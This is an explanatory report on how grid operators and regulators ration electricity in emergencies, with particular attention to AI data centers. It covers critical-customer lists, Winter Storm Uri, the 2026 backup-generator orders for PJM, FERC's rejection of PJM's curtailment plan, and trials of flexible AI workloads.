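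Texas rules recognize critical public safety customers (hospitals, police and fire stations, important water plants), industrial customers whose premises would become dangerous without power, and homes where someone depends on an electric medical device. Customers or their doctors generally have to apply, and home registrations expire. The status gives the utility a reason to leave a circuit out of rotating outages, but it does not guarantee power, and a storm can still bring down the line. Anyone who runs a clinic or call center should therefore ask the utility whether the site is on its list of critical customers and whether the feeder that serves it is scheduled for load shedding. A listed site can end up on a scheduled feeder after the utility rearranges its circuits.

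A longer list of critical loads makes the outages worse for everyone else. Suppose a utility's customers would use 10,000 MW in a storm. Circuits with critical loads take 3,000 MW of that. The utility reserves another 2,500 MW for the automatic relays that act when frequency collapses, since a circuit that is already off cannot help then. That leaves 4,500 MW to rotate. The share of time each of those circuits spends without power is

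f = megawatts to cut / 4,500

An order to cut 900 MW keeps each rotating circuit off a fifth of the time, and an order to cut 2,600 MW keeps it off 58 percent of the time. If the utility had marked another 1,500 MW as critical, only 3,000 MW would be left to rotate, and the 2,600 MW order would keep those circuits off 87 percent of the time. The critical list therefore loses its value if every data center that serves a hospital joins it.

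### Winter Storm Uri and the gas supply

In the early hours of February 15, 2021, Texas had to cut about a quarter of the power its residents would otherwise have used, as in the 2,600 MW case above. ERCOT required utilities to keep a quarter of their load on automatic relays, which left few circuits to rotate. Operators were also reluctant to restore circuits because demand from cold homes surges after an outage. The rotation stopped, and the same neighborhoods stayed dark for days while others never lost power. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, an emergency order from January 2026, cites more than 200 deaths and billions of dollars in damage from the storm. Many of the dead froze in their homes or died trying to keep warm.

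Some of the load shedding reduced the supply of electricity. Texas gets much of its power from gas plants, and those plants depend on wells, processing plants and compressors that themselves use electricity. Most of the gas facilities that federal investigators surveyed were not on any utility's list of critical customers. Some operators had not filed the paperwork. Others had signed up for programs that paid them to use less power in an emergency, and they lost power under the grid operator's program.

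If a utility cuts a feeder carrying 5 MW, and that feeder powers a gas compressor supplying a 300 MW plant, the shortage grows by 295 MW when the plant shuts down. The utility then has to cut more feeders, which may power other compressors.

This loop's contribution to the disaster is less clear than popular accounts suggest. In their joint report, staff of FERC, NERC and its regional entities attributed 43.3 percent of the decline in gas production to freezing equipment and weather, and 21.5 percent to power losses at gas facilities. Those power losses came from lines brought down by ice as well as from deliberate cuts. Frozen equipment at power plants caused more generator outages than fuel problems did. Load shedding deepened the shortage, but exempting every gas facility from the cuts would not have prevented it.

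NERC changed its rules at little cost. Its standard EOP-011-4 requires transmission operators to identify the gas facilities that the grid depends on and give them priority for power in a shortage. Balancing authorities must also keep these facilities out of programs that pay customers to use less electricity during extreme cold. A 2021 Texas law required the state's gas and electricity regulators to designate critical gas facilities.

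Control rooms may now be coming to depend on data centers in a similar way. Suppose a utility runs its demand forecasts in a commercial data center. If an operator orders that building off the grid and its backup generators fail, the utility could lose its forecasts during the shortage. Gas companies and power plants also use cloud software. A utility identifying loads critical to the grid should ask its own vendors where their servers are.

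### Emergency orders for backup generators

Since January 2026, the federal government has repeatedly let PJM turn to backup generators at data centers and other large sites before shedding load. The orders rely on Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows the Secretary of Energy to order the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency. The department had mostly used it to keep particular power plants running. On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators about using the backup generators, whose capacity he estimated at tens of gigawatts nationwide. ERCOT received an order to use them during the storm, and PJM received its first on January 26.

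| In force | What prompted the order |
|---|---|
| January 26–31 | Winter Storm Fern |
| May 18–20 | Temperatures in the nineties (°F); PJM expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves |
| Early July, extended to July 7 | A forecast peak of 162,860 MW on July 2, then continued heat |
| July 14–21 | PJM's application of July 13; the order also covers specified power plants |
| September 1–8 | PJM's application of September 1; same scope |
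| Mid-October | Record warm temperatures |

The July and September entries come from the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* notices (2026), one for each order, which also list PJM's applications. The department announced the October emergency on October 8 in *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026). An order was still active on October 14, when PJM issued several emergency alerts, according to Trujillo's *PJM, DOE Declare Energy Grid Emergency Amid Record-Breaking Warm Temperatures* (2026).

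Owners of power plants and lines shut them for maintenance in spring and fall, when people need little heating or cooling. As Souder (2026) explains in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, data centers draw nearly the same power all year, so a warm week in the maintenance season can now leave PJM short of power. Before the May and July orders, PJM had recalled equipment from maintenance where it could.

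Under the orders, PJM may direct backup generators to run "as a last resort" before declaring level 3 or during it. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), the May order, places this step after all of PJM's other tools except voltage reduction and the reserves that respond to frequency, and before any cut to firm customers. Owners must comply and can seek payment through FERC. Most data center generators cannot feed power into the grid, but a 100 MW site that switches to its own generators leaves 100 MW more for other customers.

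PJM would have to call sites in stages. If 3,000 MW switched to generators within the same minute, the effect on voltage would resemble that of the July 22 accident. Calling ten groups of 300 MW, five minutes apart, would take 45 minutes from first to last, so PJM would have to decide well before its reserves ran out.

PJM does not seem to have used the authority by July 3, though it had come close the evening before. The Department of Energy still described the country's backup generation as "largely untapped". Less public information is available for later months. PJM must tell the department within one day which generators it has called, but the orders do not require either of them to publish the list.

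### "Other similar facilities"

Each order exempts backup generators "serving a critical reliability or backup need", such as those for defense, homeland security, first responders, air traffic control, hospitals, 911 call centers, water and wastewater plants, gas pipeline and gathering facilities, "or other similar facilities". The gas facilities were probably included because of Winter Storm Uri in 2021, when power cuts to gas facilities reduced the fuel supply to power plants.

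A hospital's own generator is clearly exempt, and so is any AI server it powers. The wording is much less clear for a commercial data center that runs the hospital's sepsis warnings or a call center's translation service. One reading relies on the first phrase: the data center's generators serve a critical need because they back up a service that patients depend on. The other relies on the examples, which are all places where the critical work itself happens, and a data center that rents servers to thousands of customers is not much like a hospital.

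The second reading seems more likely to prevail, because the orders are meant to reach data centers. The department explicitly includes "hyperscaler facilities", the very large sites of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Almost every such site probably has a hospital or police department among its customers, so the first reading would exempt nearly all of them and leave PJM with few data centers to call on.

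The text also provides no way to settle a dispute. It does not define "similar", specify who decides, or set a deadline for claiming the exemption. PJM works through the local utilities, which know how much power a building uses but not whose software runs inside. The cloud company may not know either, since hospitals often buy their AI from vendors that rent the servers. The orders also do not explain whether the owner of a building where 2 percent of the servers do medical work could claim the exemption for 2 percent of the generators, all of them or none.

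In the January and May orders, the paragraph giving PJM its power mentioned data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. The same paragraph in the July 3 order covers "backup generation resources" without naming a type of site, although the explanation before it still concerns large ones. The July order might therefore include a medium-sized office that hosts a dispatch vendor's equipment. PJM had asked only for large loads, though, so it would probably not call on such an office.

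As on July 22, a hospital would probably notice nothing while the data center ran on its generators. It would be affected later if the fuel ran out.

### What three hot evenings cost

Take a data center with 48 hours of fuel. PJM calls on it for six hours on each of three evenings, and no truck refills its tanks in between. It has

48 − (3 × 6) = 30 hours

left when a thunderstorm at the end of the heat wave cuts its power line. If the line is out for 24 hours, the calls made no difference. If it is out for 40, a full tank would have lasted throughout, but this site shuts down after 30 hours and stays off for the last ten. If it then takes as long to recover as Google's London zone did, its customers lose the service for nearly 15 hours.

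Refilling the tanks takes many trucks. A diesel generator burns about 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a 48 MW building uses about 20,000 gallons in six hours, or two and a half tanker loads of 8,000 gallons. In July, 3,869 MW of data centers left Dominion's zone. Moving that much load to generators would burn 1.6 million gallons in one evening, or about 200 tanker loads. Nearby hospitals buy from the same suppliers. Their generators are exempt from the orders, but their fuel deliveries have no special protection, so a hospital should check whether its fuel contract puts it ahead of commercial customers.

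PJM could reduce the risk by calling on different sites each evening, or by skipping any site that would be left with less than a set number of hours of fuel. The orders let PJM decide the times and limits of operation and don't require a minimum fuel level. A vendor that sells AI to hospitals can ask its data center whether the fuel figure in their contract still holds after PJM has called on the site, because "48 hours of backup" may describe the supply on an ordinary day.

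The calls also have a benefit, because three evenings of real use would reveal generator faults that a monthly test misses. A generator that fails to start while the grid still has power does little harm, since the building can stay connected while staff fix it.

### Texas: a standing rule for sites above 75 MW

The federal orders last only days, but Texas put a similar power into permanent law with Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. The law covers customers of 75 MW or more at one site.

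A site that connects after December 31, 2025, must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect it during load shedding. Large sites must disclose backup generators that can carry at least half of their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used the services it buys on the market, it can have the utility tell such a site to run those generators or use less power. The law also requires ERCOT to create a paid service in which large customers can volunteer to reduce demand before an emergency begins. The state's Public Utility Commission has split the details among separate rules on connection standards, forecasting and the paid service.

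Texas exempts sites critical to the gas supply from the disconnection requirement, along with industrial customers whose premises would become dangerous without power. The second exemption depends on danger at the customer's own premises, so a data center whose failure endangered a patient in another building would not qualify on that ground. The federal exemption leaves open whether such a data center would qualify.

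The Texas law is easier to plan around than a federal order. A data center owner knows before building that the site will have to run without the grid at times, and can buy larger fuel tanks or sell the interruptible space to customers whose work can wait. A hospital's vendor can ask whether its servers are in a building that connected before or after the cutoff date.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

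PJM tried to write its own standing rule because it was concerned about growth in demand. Demand is forecast to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centers account for 30 GW of that, according to the American Public Power Association. In January 2026, a letter from PJM's board, PJM (2026), announced a policy called "Connect and Manage", under which new large customers that did not bring new generation would reduce their use before other customers lost power. PJM's market monitor wanted a stricter rule that would let PJM turn away large customers the grid could not serve reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC denied the monitor's complaint in March because the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unlawful without that authority.

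By July the policy had become "Interim Resource Adequacy Service". According to PJM (2026), a new data center could connect without waiting for a new power plant if it agreed to reduce its load or switch to its own generators in rare, defined circumstances. PJM filed the plan with FERC on August 13. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* lists the main terms. The plan applied to new loads of at least 50 MW at one site that had not secured supply, with a cutoff of June 1, 2027, and did not apply to existing sites. PJM would cut these new loads before calling on customers who are paid to reduce their use, and would pay the new loads half the hourly penalty rate that applies to those customers.

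PJM would not have chosen the buildings. It would have given each zone a share in proportion to its new large load without new generation, and states and utilities would have decided which sites to cut. Suppose PJM needed 2,000 MW, and one zone had 6,000 of the region's 10,000 MW of such load. That zone would have to find

2,000 × 6,000/10,000 = 1,200 MW

and every site in it would cut a fifth, or a few would go to their generators entirely. Compare that with a cut shared according to total demand. On the morning of July 22, Dominion's zone had 17 percent of PJM's load, so its share of a 2,000 MW cut would have been about 350 MW, and the other 1,650 MW would have come from customers elsewhere. The plan would have concentrated the cuts where the new data centers are.

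It would also have excluded these loads when setting how much capacity PJM buys in its auctions from 2029–30 onward, so that other customers would not pay for plants to serve them. This exclusion mattered as much for electricity bills as for blackouts.

### FERC's rejection

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, objecting in part that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

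The first objection rests on the Federal Power Act, under which FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. States regulate sales to final customers, including data centers that buy from their local utility. A rule deciding which of a utility's customers must go without power therefore looks like a term of retail service, even if a regional operator writes it. PJM had left the choice of sites to states and utilities, but it would still have set the conditions of the new service and required every utility to offer it.

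The second objection is about equal treatment, since federal law forbids undue discrimination between similar customers. Under PJM's plan, two identical 100 MW buildings on the same street could have had different rights because one connected earlier. PJM would reply that the buildings differ in an important way because the grid had enough power plants to serve the first but not the second. But a household that moves into a new house also adds demand without adding supply, and nobody proposes cutting its power first.

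FERC kept two small pieces of PJM's plan, according to *Strike Two* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry newsletter. Breslin's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (2026) reports that PJM can go ahead with tracking very large users. PJM had proposed a registry with each site's size, location, starting date, backup generation and fuel type, which would give emergency planners a much better view than they had in January. None of these fields would show how many hours of fuel a site holds or whether it runs services for hospitals.

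FERC's decision left the matter largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A state can tell utilities within its borders to put data centers first for load shedding, but it cannot easily make the cuts fall on a neighboring state's data centers. A state that wants data center investment also has a reason to be lenient with its own.

FERC has a separate case open on how grid operators connect large customers. Its June order to PJM cited "a host of urgent challenges" in serving them reliably and affordably (FERC, 2026). FERC sent such orders only to regional operators and left the issue open in areas where utilities run the grid themselves, according to the law firm White & Case. The operators responded on November 16. PJM proposed studying requests from new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review, while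 others focused on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity, and cost transparency (Howland, 2026). Matching supply to demand before connection would make shortages rarer, but operators would still have to decide whom to cut in the meantime, so PJM still depends on paid reductions, emergency orders and rotating outages for the coming winter.

### Britain and Ireland

Britain has a national plan for rationing electricity, the Electricity Supply Emergency Code. If voluntary savings and limits on large users are not enough, network companies cut off power to areas in turn for three hours at a time. The code assigns customers to 18 groups. If three groups are off at any time, each group has about nine cuts a week and is without power for a sixth of the time. The country has not needed such a rota since the 1970s.

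Protected sites are exempt from the rota. The code covers services such as major hospitals, large airports, essential water and sewage works and some telecommunications. A site generally has to apply to its network company, and it usually needs its own supply line so that the rest of the street can still be cut off. Britain declared data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brings government support in a crisis but does not put a building on the protected list. A British hospital that relies on a commercial data center therefore has the same gap as an American one, although its vendor can look up the categories and apply in advance.

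Ireland has gone furthest in treating data centers as a special case, because they used 22 percent of its metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the energy regulator told network companies to consider, when judging connection requests, whether a data center could supply its own generation or storage and reduce its demand when the grid was short of power. In December 2025 it required new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand. PJM wanted something similar, but its plan failed because authority was divided between federal and state governments, whereas Ireland has one regulator for the whole chain from power plant to customer.

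### Owners, households and states

Data center owners object to rules that apply to them alone. They pay for electricity under the same tariffs as other industrial customers, and their data centers serve banks, hospitals and governments. Their generators are meant to protect that work, and local permits often limit how long diesel engines may run. When PJM floated an earlier, compulsory version of its plan in 2025, the industry's trade group objected that it was discriminatory and beyond PJM's authority. FERC later rejected the new version on the same two grounds. Many owners are more open to voluntary deals that let flexible customers connect sooner or pay less.

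Consumer advocates focus on who causes the shortage and who pays for it. PJM's market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and forecast data center demand had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of a single year's capacity auction, which other customers share. Most households have no backup generator, and some people died after days without heat during Winter Storm Uri. On this view, data centers should lose power first because they can run on diesel for an evening, while a rotating outage could leave a family without heat or a relative's oxygen.

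States want to keep deciding who loses power first because they are accountable for both jobs and outages. They have legal grounds for this, and local utilities know which feeders serve hospitals. But all of PJM's states draw on the same reserves. If each state spares its data centers and hopes the others will cut theirs, the grid operator ends up cutting power to homes in all of them.

The strongest argument for cutting power to data centers first is that they can switch to diesel generators, while a house goes dark. The argument fails for a site without enough backup for its full load, which would have to shut down some of its computing, and for a site that has used up its fuel on earlier evenings. An operator deciding on a hot afternoon would need to know how much of each site's load its backup can carry and how much fuel it has left. The registry that survived FERC's decision would supply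 only part of the information about backup capacity.

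## Sorting AI workloads by how long they can wait

A data center can meet an order to cut its load by switching to diesel or by doing less computing. Much of the work in an AI data center can wait for hours. A company can pause the training of a new model for an evening and finish slightly later, but a nurse using a translation app to ask a patient about allergies needs the answer in seconds. An operator who can separate urgent work from work that can wait can cut the data center's load a lot while keeping the hospital's tools on ordinary power and saving the diesel for an outage.

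### What waiting costs

| Work | How long it can wait | What the operator can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Hours or days | Save the model and pause, or slow the chips | Idle chips and a later finish |
| Batch jobs, such as summarizing a year of records | Until a deadline, often the next morning | Postpone them | A backlog to clear afterward |
| Interactive use, such as chatbots | Seconds | Send requests to another region, or answer more slowly | Spare chips elsewhere |
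| Inference that a critical service is waiting for | Seconds or minutes | Leave it alone and cut something else | Deeper cuts for the other three |

Training can stop and restart because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model. With a few minutes' notice, it can save a new checkpoint and lose almost no work. If the power limit arrives without notice, the run restarts from its last checkpoint, so a run that saves once an hour loses half an hour of work on average.

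When a job is paused, the idle equipment usually costs more than the lost work. If a chip draws 1 kilowatt and earns its owner $2 an hour, pausing it costs $2 for each kilowatt-hour saved, or $2,000 per megawatt-hour. A diesel generator that burns 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, at $4 a gallon, costs $280 per megawatt-hour in fuel. At these prices, an owner who is free to choose will run the generators. Slowing the chips can be cheaper than stopping them, because slightly lowering a chip's power limit usually slows it only a little.

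Moving training to another region is harder than pausing it. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's scheduling software ran about 30 percent of the company's training work in more than one region over 30 days. The software moved jobs from day to day to balance the supply of chips, but nobody has shown that large training runs can move from hour to hour to help a grid.

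### Trials in Phoenix, London and Virginia

Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for cutting data centers' power use, ran the best-documented trials, working with Nvidia, EPRI and several utilities. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes two more. Most of each paper's authors work for Emerald AI, and the rest work for its partners.

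| | Phoenix, May 2025 | London, December 2025 | Virginia to Illinois, during a winter peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center | 96 newer Nvidia chips at the cloud company Nebius (130 kW) | 80 Nvidia chips in each of two Oracle data centers (60 kW each) |
| Utility or grid partner | Salt River Project | National Grid | PJM and the Chicago utility ComEd |
| What the test required | A 25% cut for three hours on two days of peak demand | 22 events in five days, some without notice | A lower power limit on the Virginia chips for three hours |
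| Result | Met the target both times | Met more than 200 power targets, including a 30% cut within 40 seconds | Moved about 10% of requests to Chicago |

In Phoenix, the researchers gave every job one of four labels. "Flex 0" jobs could not slow down, and the others could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average speed over three to six hours. The software limited the chips' power, paused some jobs or gave them fewer chips. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, no job lost more speed than its label allowed.

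That result depends heavily on the labels, which the researchers chose with their industry partners. No paying customer had to accept a job at half speed. In one of the four mixes of work, the labels let even the inference jobs slow down. The researchers had also measured in advance how each job responded to less power, which a cloud company could not do for every customer. The trial was also small. At 400 watts each, 256 chips draw about 100 kilowatts, so the cut saved roughly 25 kilowatts.

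The London trial was a harder test because the software had no advance information about which jobs would arrive or finish. It kept power use 10 to 40 percent lower for two to ten hours while high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed. But EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* notes that the cluster was not in production use during the test, and that its jobs were all training, fine-tuning and batch work. The trial is therefore good evidence about work that can wait, but it did not test jobs where a person is waiting for an answer.

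The third trial did test interactive use. Replies from the Virginia cluster began about 30 milliseconds later than usual, which no user would notice. Chicago's replies slowed briefly until the software there added chips. A benchmarking program generated the requests, though Williams and colleagues describe them as live traffic. Chicago's power use rose by only 3.1 kilowatts.

Where the work went matters too. Northern Virginia and Chicago are both on the PJM grid. Moving work between them can relieve overloaded lines in Virginia, but it would do almost nothing to ease a shortage across all of PJM, because the same reserves supply both places.

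EPRI planned a test with nearly 100 MW of AI load for late 2026. It would be several hundred times larger than any of these trials and would provide much more evidence on whether cooling and power equipment can reduce their power use when the chips do.

### Agreements with utilities

Before 2025, Google cut non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several US states, Europe and Taiwan. In March 2026 it announced that its long-term contracts with US utilities now included 1 GW of such cuts. Rahkonen (2026) notes in the Uptime Institute briefing *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response* that Google has not disclosed how long the cuts can last, how much each site must cut or whether the cuts are mandatory.

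OpenAI's agreement in Georgia is more specific. Its planned campus in Effingham County is expected to need about 3,200 MW, and for 25 years Georgia Power will be able to cut that by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. State regulators have approved the contract, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. The maximum cut, about 31 percent, is within the range that the London trial achieved on a far smaller scale. OpenAI says it wants similar arrangements at its future campuses.

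The industry's attitude to availability seems to be changing. In *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026), John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, said that a year earlier another large company was still defending "five nines", the idea that a data center must be available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. "I don't think anybody's doing that now," he said. A hospital whose vendor has promised five nines should ask whether the data center's new power contract still supports it.

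### How much new load the grid could take

In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched a coalition for flexible data centers (Harder 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). The coalition says flexible operation would let the existing US grid take roughly 100 GW of new load. Estimates of this size go back to *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues.

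The Duke researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid operators and utilities that serve 95 percent of US peak load. To each they added a constant new load and cut it whenever the total would have passed the highest demand on record for that season. In any hour, the cut is

max(0, L + N − P)

where L is existing demand, N is the new load and P is the record. Take a grid with a summer record of 100 GW and 5 GW of new data centers. When other customers use 94 GW, the data centers run at full power. When the others use 97 GW, the data centers have to give up 2 GW.

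| Share of the new load's yearly energy that is cut | New load the grid could take | Average hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

A 0.25 percent cut in a year's electricity use equals 22 hours at full power. Spread over 85 hours, the cut averages about a quarter of the load, the same reduction achieved in the Phoenix trial. The data centers would keep at least half their power in 88 percent of those hours.

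The estimate leaves out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start and change their output. Norris and colleagues wrote that it should not be taken as an accurate figure for the load the system can add. They also wrote that it might be too low, because grid operators keep more generating capacity than their past peaks required. Norris, then a doctoral student, has since taken an energy policy job at Google, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*.

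The most detailed criticism comes from Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom Available to New Large Loads*. Two of the three work at EPRI, which also took part in the trials. Their model covers 16 US regions, finds the cheapest way to run the grid in each hour, and holds power plants and batteries at 2024 levels. They agree with Duke on the energy figure, finding that adding 100 GW meant cutting 0.5 percent of the new load's energy, but they disagree with Duke about what those cuts would require of a data center.

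With only 50 GW of new load, 14 of the 16 regions needed to cut that load by more than 90 percent in at least one hour, because a region with no spare capacity at its yearly peak has to cut almost all of the new load in that hour, however little it cuts during the rest of the year. Such deep cuts would last only about two hours a year on average. But a site that can pause only a quarter of its computing would still need generators or batteries for the rest, or would have to shut down.

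The planned locations of data centers make things worse. EPRI expects 49 GW of new data center load by 2030, about 13 GW of it in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The model would have put less than 4 GW there. If developers build in the locations they have announced and nobody adds power plants, data centers in that region would face cuts during more than 550 hours a year.

Johnson and colleagues call their figures upper bounds because their model ignores transmission limits inside each region and uses a single year of weather. However, they also assume that no region had spare capacity in 2024, so any region that did could take more load than they estimate. The 100 GW figure is still a poor basis for approving connections. It could hold only if developers chose sites to suit the grid and equipped them to cut their power use to almost nothing, and trials so far have achieved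 cuts of up to 40 percent.

### Cutting 25 MW from a 100 MW site

A hypothetical data center uses 45 MW for training, 25 MW for batch jobs, 27 MW for interactive use and 3 MW for a hospital network's sepsis warnings and translation. The utility asks it to cut its power use by 25 MW for three hours.

Pausing 25 of the 45 MW of training, or 56 percent, is enough. The operator saves checkpoints and reduces power over 15 minutes, because a sudden cut could itself disturb the grid. The paused runs finish about three hours late. The pause does not affect batch jobs, chatbot users or the hospital. Afterward the operator resumes the training gradually, as the utilities in Phoenix required.

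If the training is a single run across all the chips, the operator can't pause half of it. The operator has to give the run fewer chips, slow every chip, or pause all 45 MW of training and use the extra 20 MW to get ahead on batch jobs.

If the utility opens the site's breaker instead, the grid gets 100 MW of relief when it needed 25, and the whole site, including the hospital's 3 MW, switches to batteries and then generators. The breaker cannot cut power to the training alone, because the training and the hospital's requests may run on servers in the same row. Running the generators for six hours would use about 42,000 gallons of diesel, and the hospital's tools would depend on every generator starting.

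To meet a cut of 90 MW, the kind Johnson and colleagues found in most regions, the operator has to combine measures. Pausing all the training and batch jobs saves 70 MW. The operator then moves 20 MW of interactive use to another region or runs it on generators. The remaining 10 MW from the grid is still three times what the hospital needs.

Sorting the work helps in a blackout as well. If the site has fuel for 48 hours at full load and pauses everything that can wait, it needs only 30 MW, and the fuel lasts

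48 × 100/30 = 160 hours

or somewhat less, because cooling and network equipment do not shrink in proportion. For the hospital, that could matter more than anything the site does in a shortage. It should ask its vendor whether the data center would pause other customers' training to save fuel.

### Labeling the work

All of this assumes someone has told the data center which 3 MW belongs to the hospital. That information has to pass through several companies.

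1. The hospital tells its vendor how long it can do without each tool. It already has these times from planning its own fallback, such as 15 minutes for translation and a day for note drafting.
2. The vendor attaches the time to each job or request, and to the services the tool needs, such as logins and storage.
3. The cloud company, and any AI company whose model the vendor uses, keep the label as they pass the work on.
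4. The data center's operator adds up the megawatts under each label and tells the utility how far the site can cut, how fast, for how long and how soon it can do it again.
5. The operator makes a real cut on a quiet day, and the hospital checks that its tools kept working.

A time limit is more useful than a "critical" label. A nightly batch job that loads laboratory results into the sepsis tool can wait until 5 a.m. but not until noon, so a yes-or-no label would be wrong for half the day.

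The utility does not need to see the labels. Khanal and colleagues explain that a grid operator sees only the power a site draws at its connection point, and cannot tell whether a drop came from paused training or from a generator. They therefore sort load into firm, shiftable and interruptible parts. In the example, the site would declare 30 MW as firm and 70 MW as available for cuts.

EPRI's *DCFlex Flex MOSAIC Framework* (2026) offers a voluntary vocabulary for such declarations, with five classes. Class A, the easiest, means cutting load for up to five hours at a time, with a day's notice, in about 88 hours a year. Rahkonen reports that a site can qualify by making 20 percent of its computing flexible, so the example site could qualify with training alone. The classes describe the load a site cuts but not what the remaining load is for, so a Class A site might keep its chatbots running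 and pause the hospital's AI.

### Why labels can fail

Many data center operators cannot see what work their buildings are running. In a colocation data center, the owner rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenants run their own servers. Rahkonen points out that such an owner can reduce computing only if its contracts with tenants provide for it. Each tenant needs its own agreement, and Norris and colleagues list the difficulty of sharing costs and rewards among tenants as one reason data centers have rarely joined programs that pay for cuts in power use. Cloud companies control their servers but may know only how many a customer has rented. A hospital's vendor can label its own work, but it cannot stop another customer's training run.

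If the top label is free, customers also have a reason to mark work as urgent when it can wait. Suppose they mark 80 percent of the training and batch work in the example as urgent. The operator can then pause only 14 MW, which is 11 MW short of the 25 MW cut.

Charging more for urgent work would discourage customers from marking jobs as urgent when they could wait, and cloud companies already sell cheaper computing to customers who can wait. But a small clinic may be unable to afford the highest price for a tool that its patients need as much as a large hospital's patients do. Audits are fairer. If a customer marks a job as urgent and then leaves it in a queue for six hours, an audit can show that the job could wait.

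Demand for AI may also rise during an emergency. Hurricane Helene brought some call centers almost seven times their usual calls, and each call that AI transcribes or translates adds inference. If interactive use at the example site grows from 27 to 40 MW and the hospital network's from 3 to 6 MW, the work that cannot wait rises from 30 to 46 MW. Under a limit of 75 MW, that leaves only 29 MW for training and batch jobs, so the operator has to pause 41 MW of them instead of 25. A site should therefore base the firm load it declares on its worst day.

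Backup regions may be full when everyone needs them. The Chicago cluster in the trial had chips to spare, but parts of Google's two remaining London zones did not after the third failed. A region that looks full may still have room if much of its work is training, since the operator can pause a run and give the chips to the hospital's requests. That works only if the chips can run the hospital's model, a copy of the model is already there, and the labels mean the same thing in both regions. A vendor should test this with a real transfer when the other region is busy.

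## Writing reliability rules for AI

A label on a hospital's requests protects the hospital only if someone is required to honor it, and so far no one is. A regulator could make labels compulsory, or could decide not to regulate what a data center computes. The people who write or lobby over these rules favor one of five approaches: treat a data center like any other customer, set rules by size and electrical behavior, cut power to AI first in a shortage, protect AI as critical infrastructure, or ensure that the hospitals, call centers and grid operators that use AI can manage without it.

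The approaches mostly concern different events, so they compete less than their supporters suggest. For example, a limit on how equipment behaves during a 50-millisecond voltage dip does not help a hospital whose vendor runs out of diesel on the third day of a blackout.

### The same rules for every customer

Many data center owners want the tariff and connection terms that apply to other industrial customers. The grid delivers the same current to a steel mill and a server hall, and the mill can disturb the grid more, since an electric arc furnace's demand can swing by tens of megawatts within seconds. Separate rules for data centers could also be challenged as discriminatory, and discrimination was one of FERC's grounds for rejecting PJM's plan in October. A rule that covers all industrial customers also still applies when a building switches from storing files to training models.

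Regulators have partly taken this view. In its June 2026 orders to regional grid operators, FERC defined large loads as commercial or industrial customers at a single site with a peak of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kV, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. A 60 MW paper mill would therefore face the same terms as a 60 MW data center. Besides ride-through, the orders call for hourly load forecasts, live measurements, and equipment for disconnecting the site remotely at the customer's expense.

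NERC objects that grid companies do not yet know how data centers behave. NERC (2026) found that the companies it surveyed had long experience with conventional loads, such as paper mills, but generally lacked adequate procedures for computational ones. Most motors in a mill coast through a voltage dip that lasts a twentieth of a second, and owners set their protection differently from plant to plant, whereas neighboring data centers may all switch to batteries at once.

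Supporters of neutral rules can reply that this argument supports regulating the behavior wherever it occurs. A hydrogen plant or battery factory also draws its power through electronics and might also disconnect in a dip. Texas combines the two approaches. Its 75 MW threshold applies equally to industrial and computational customers, as Brinckman (2026) notes in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, while its ride-through requirements cover data centers and cryptocurrency mines.

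### Rules by size and electrical behavior

NERC bases registration on "specific physical and electrical criteria" (NERC, 2026). Its definition of a computational load site mentions AI, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software, but the consequences are the same for every use listed. NERC's legal authority covers each user, owner or operator of the high-voltage grid in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii, according to ERCOT's *NERC Update* (2026), so it can regulate a data center directly. It has no authority over whether a hospital's software keeps running.

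MISO proposed a similar split. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO would classify any load above 50 MW as large, and a large load with at least 25 MW of information technology equipment as computational, which would let it aim some requirements at data centers. A 120 MW factory with a 30 MW server hall would be computational under MISO's definition but probably not under NERC's, which requires a site to "primarily" contain information technology.

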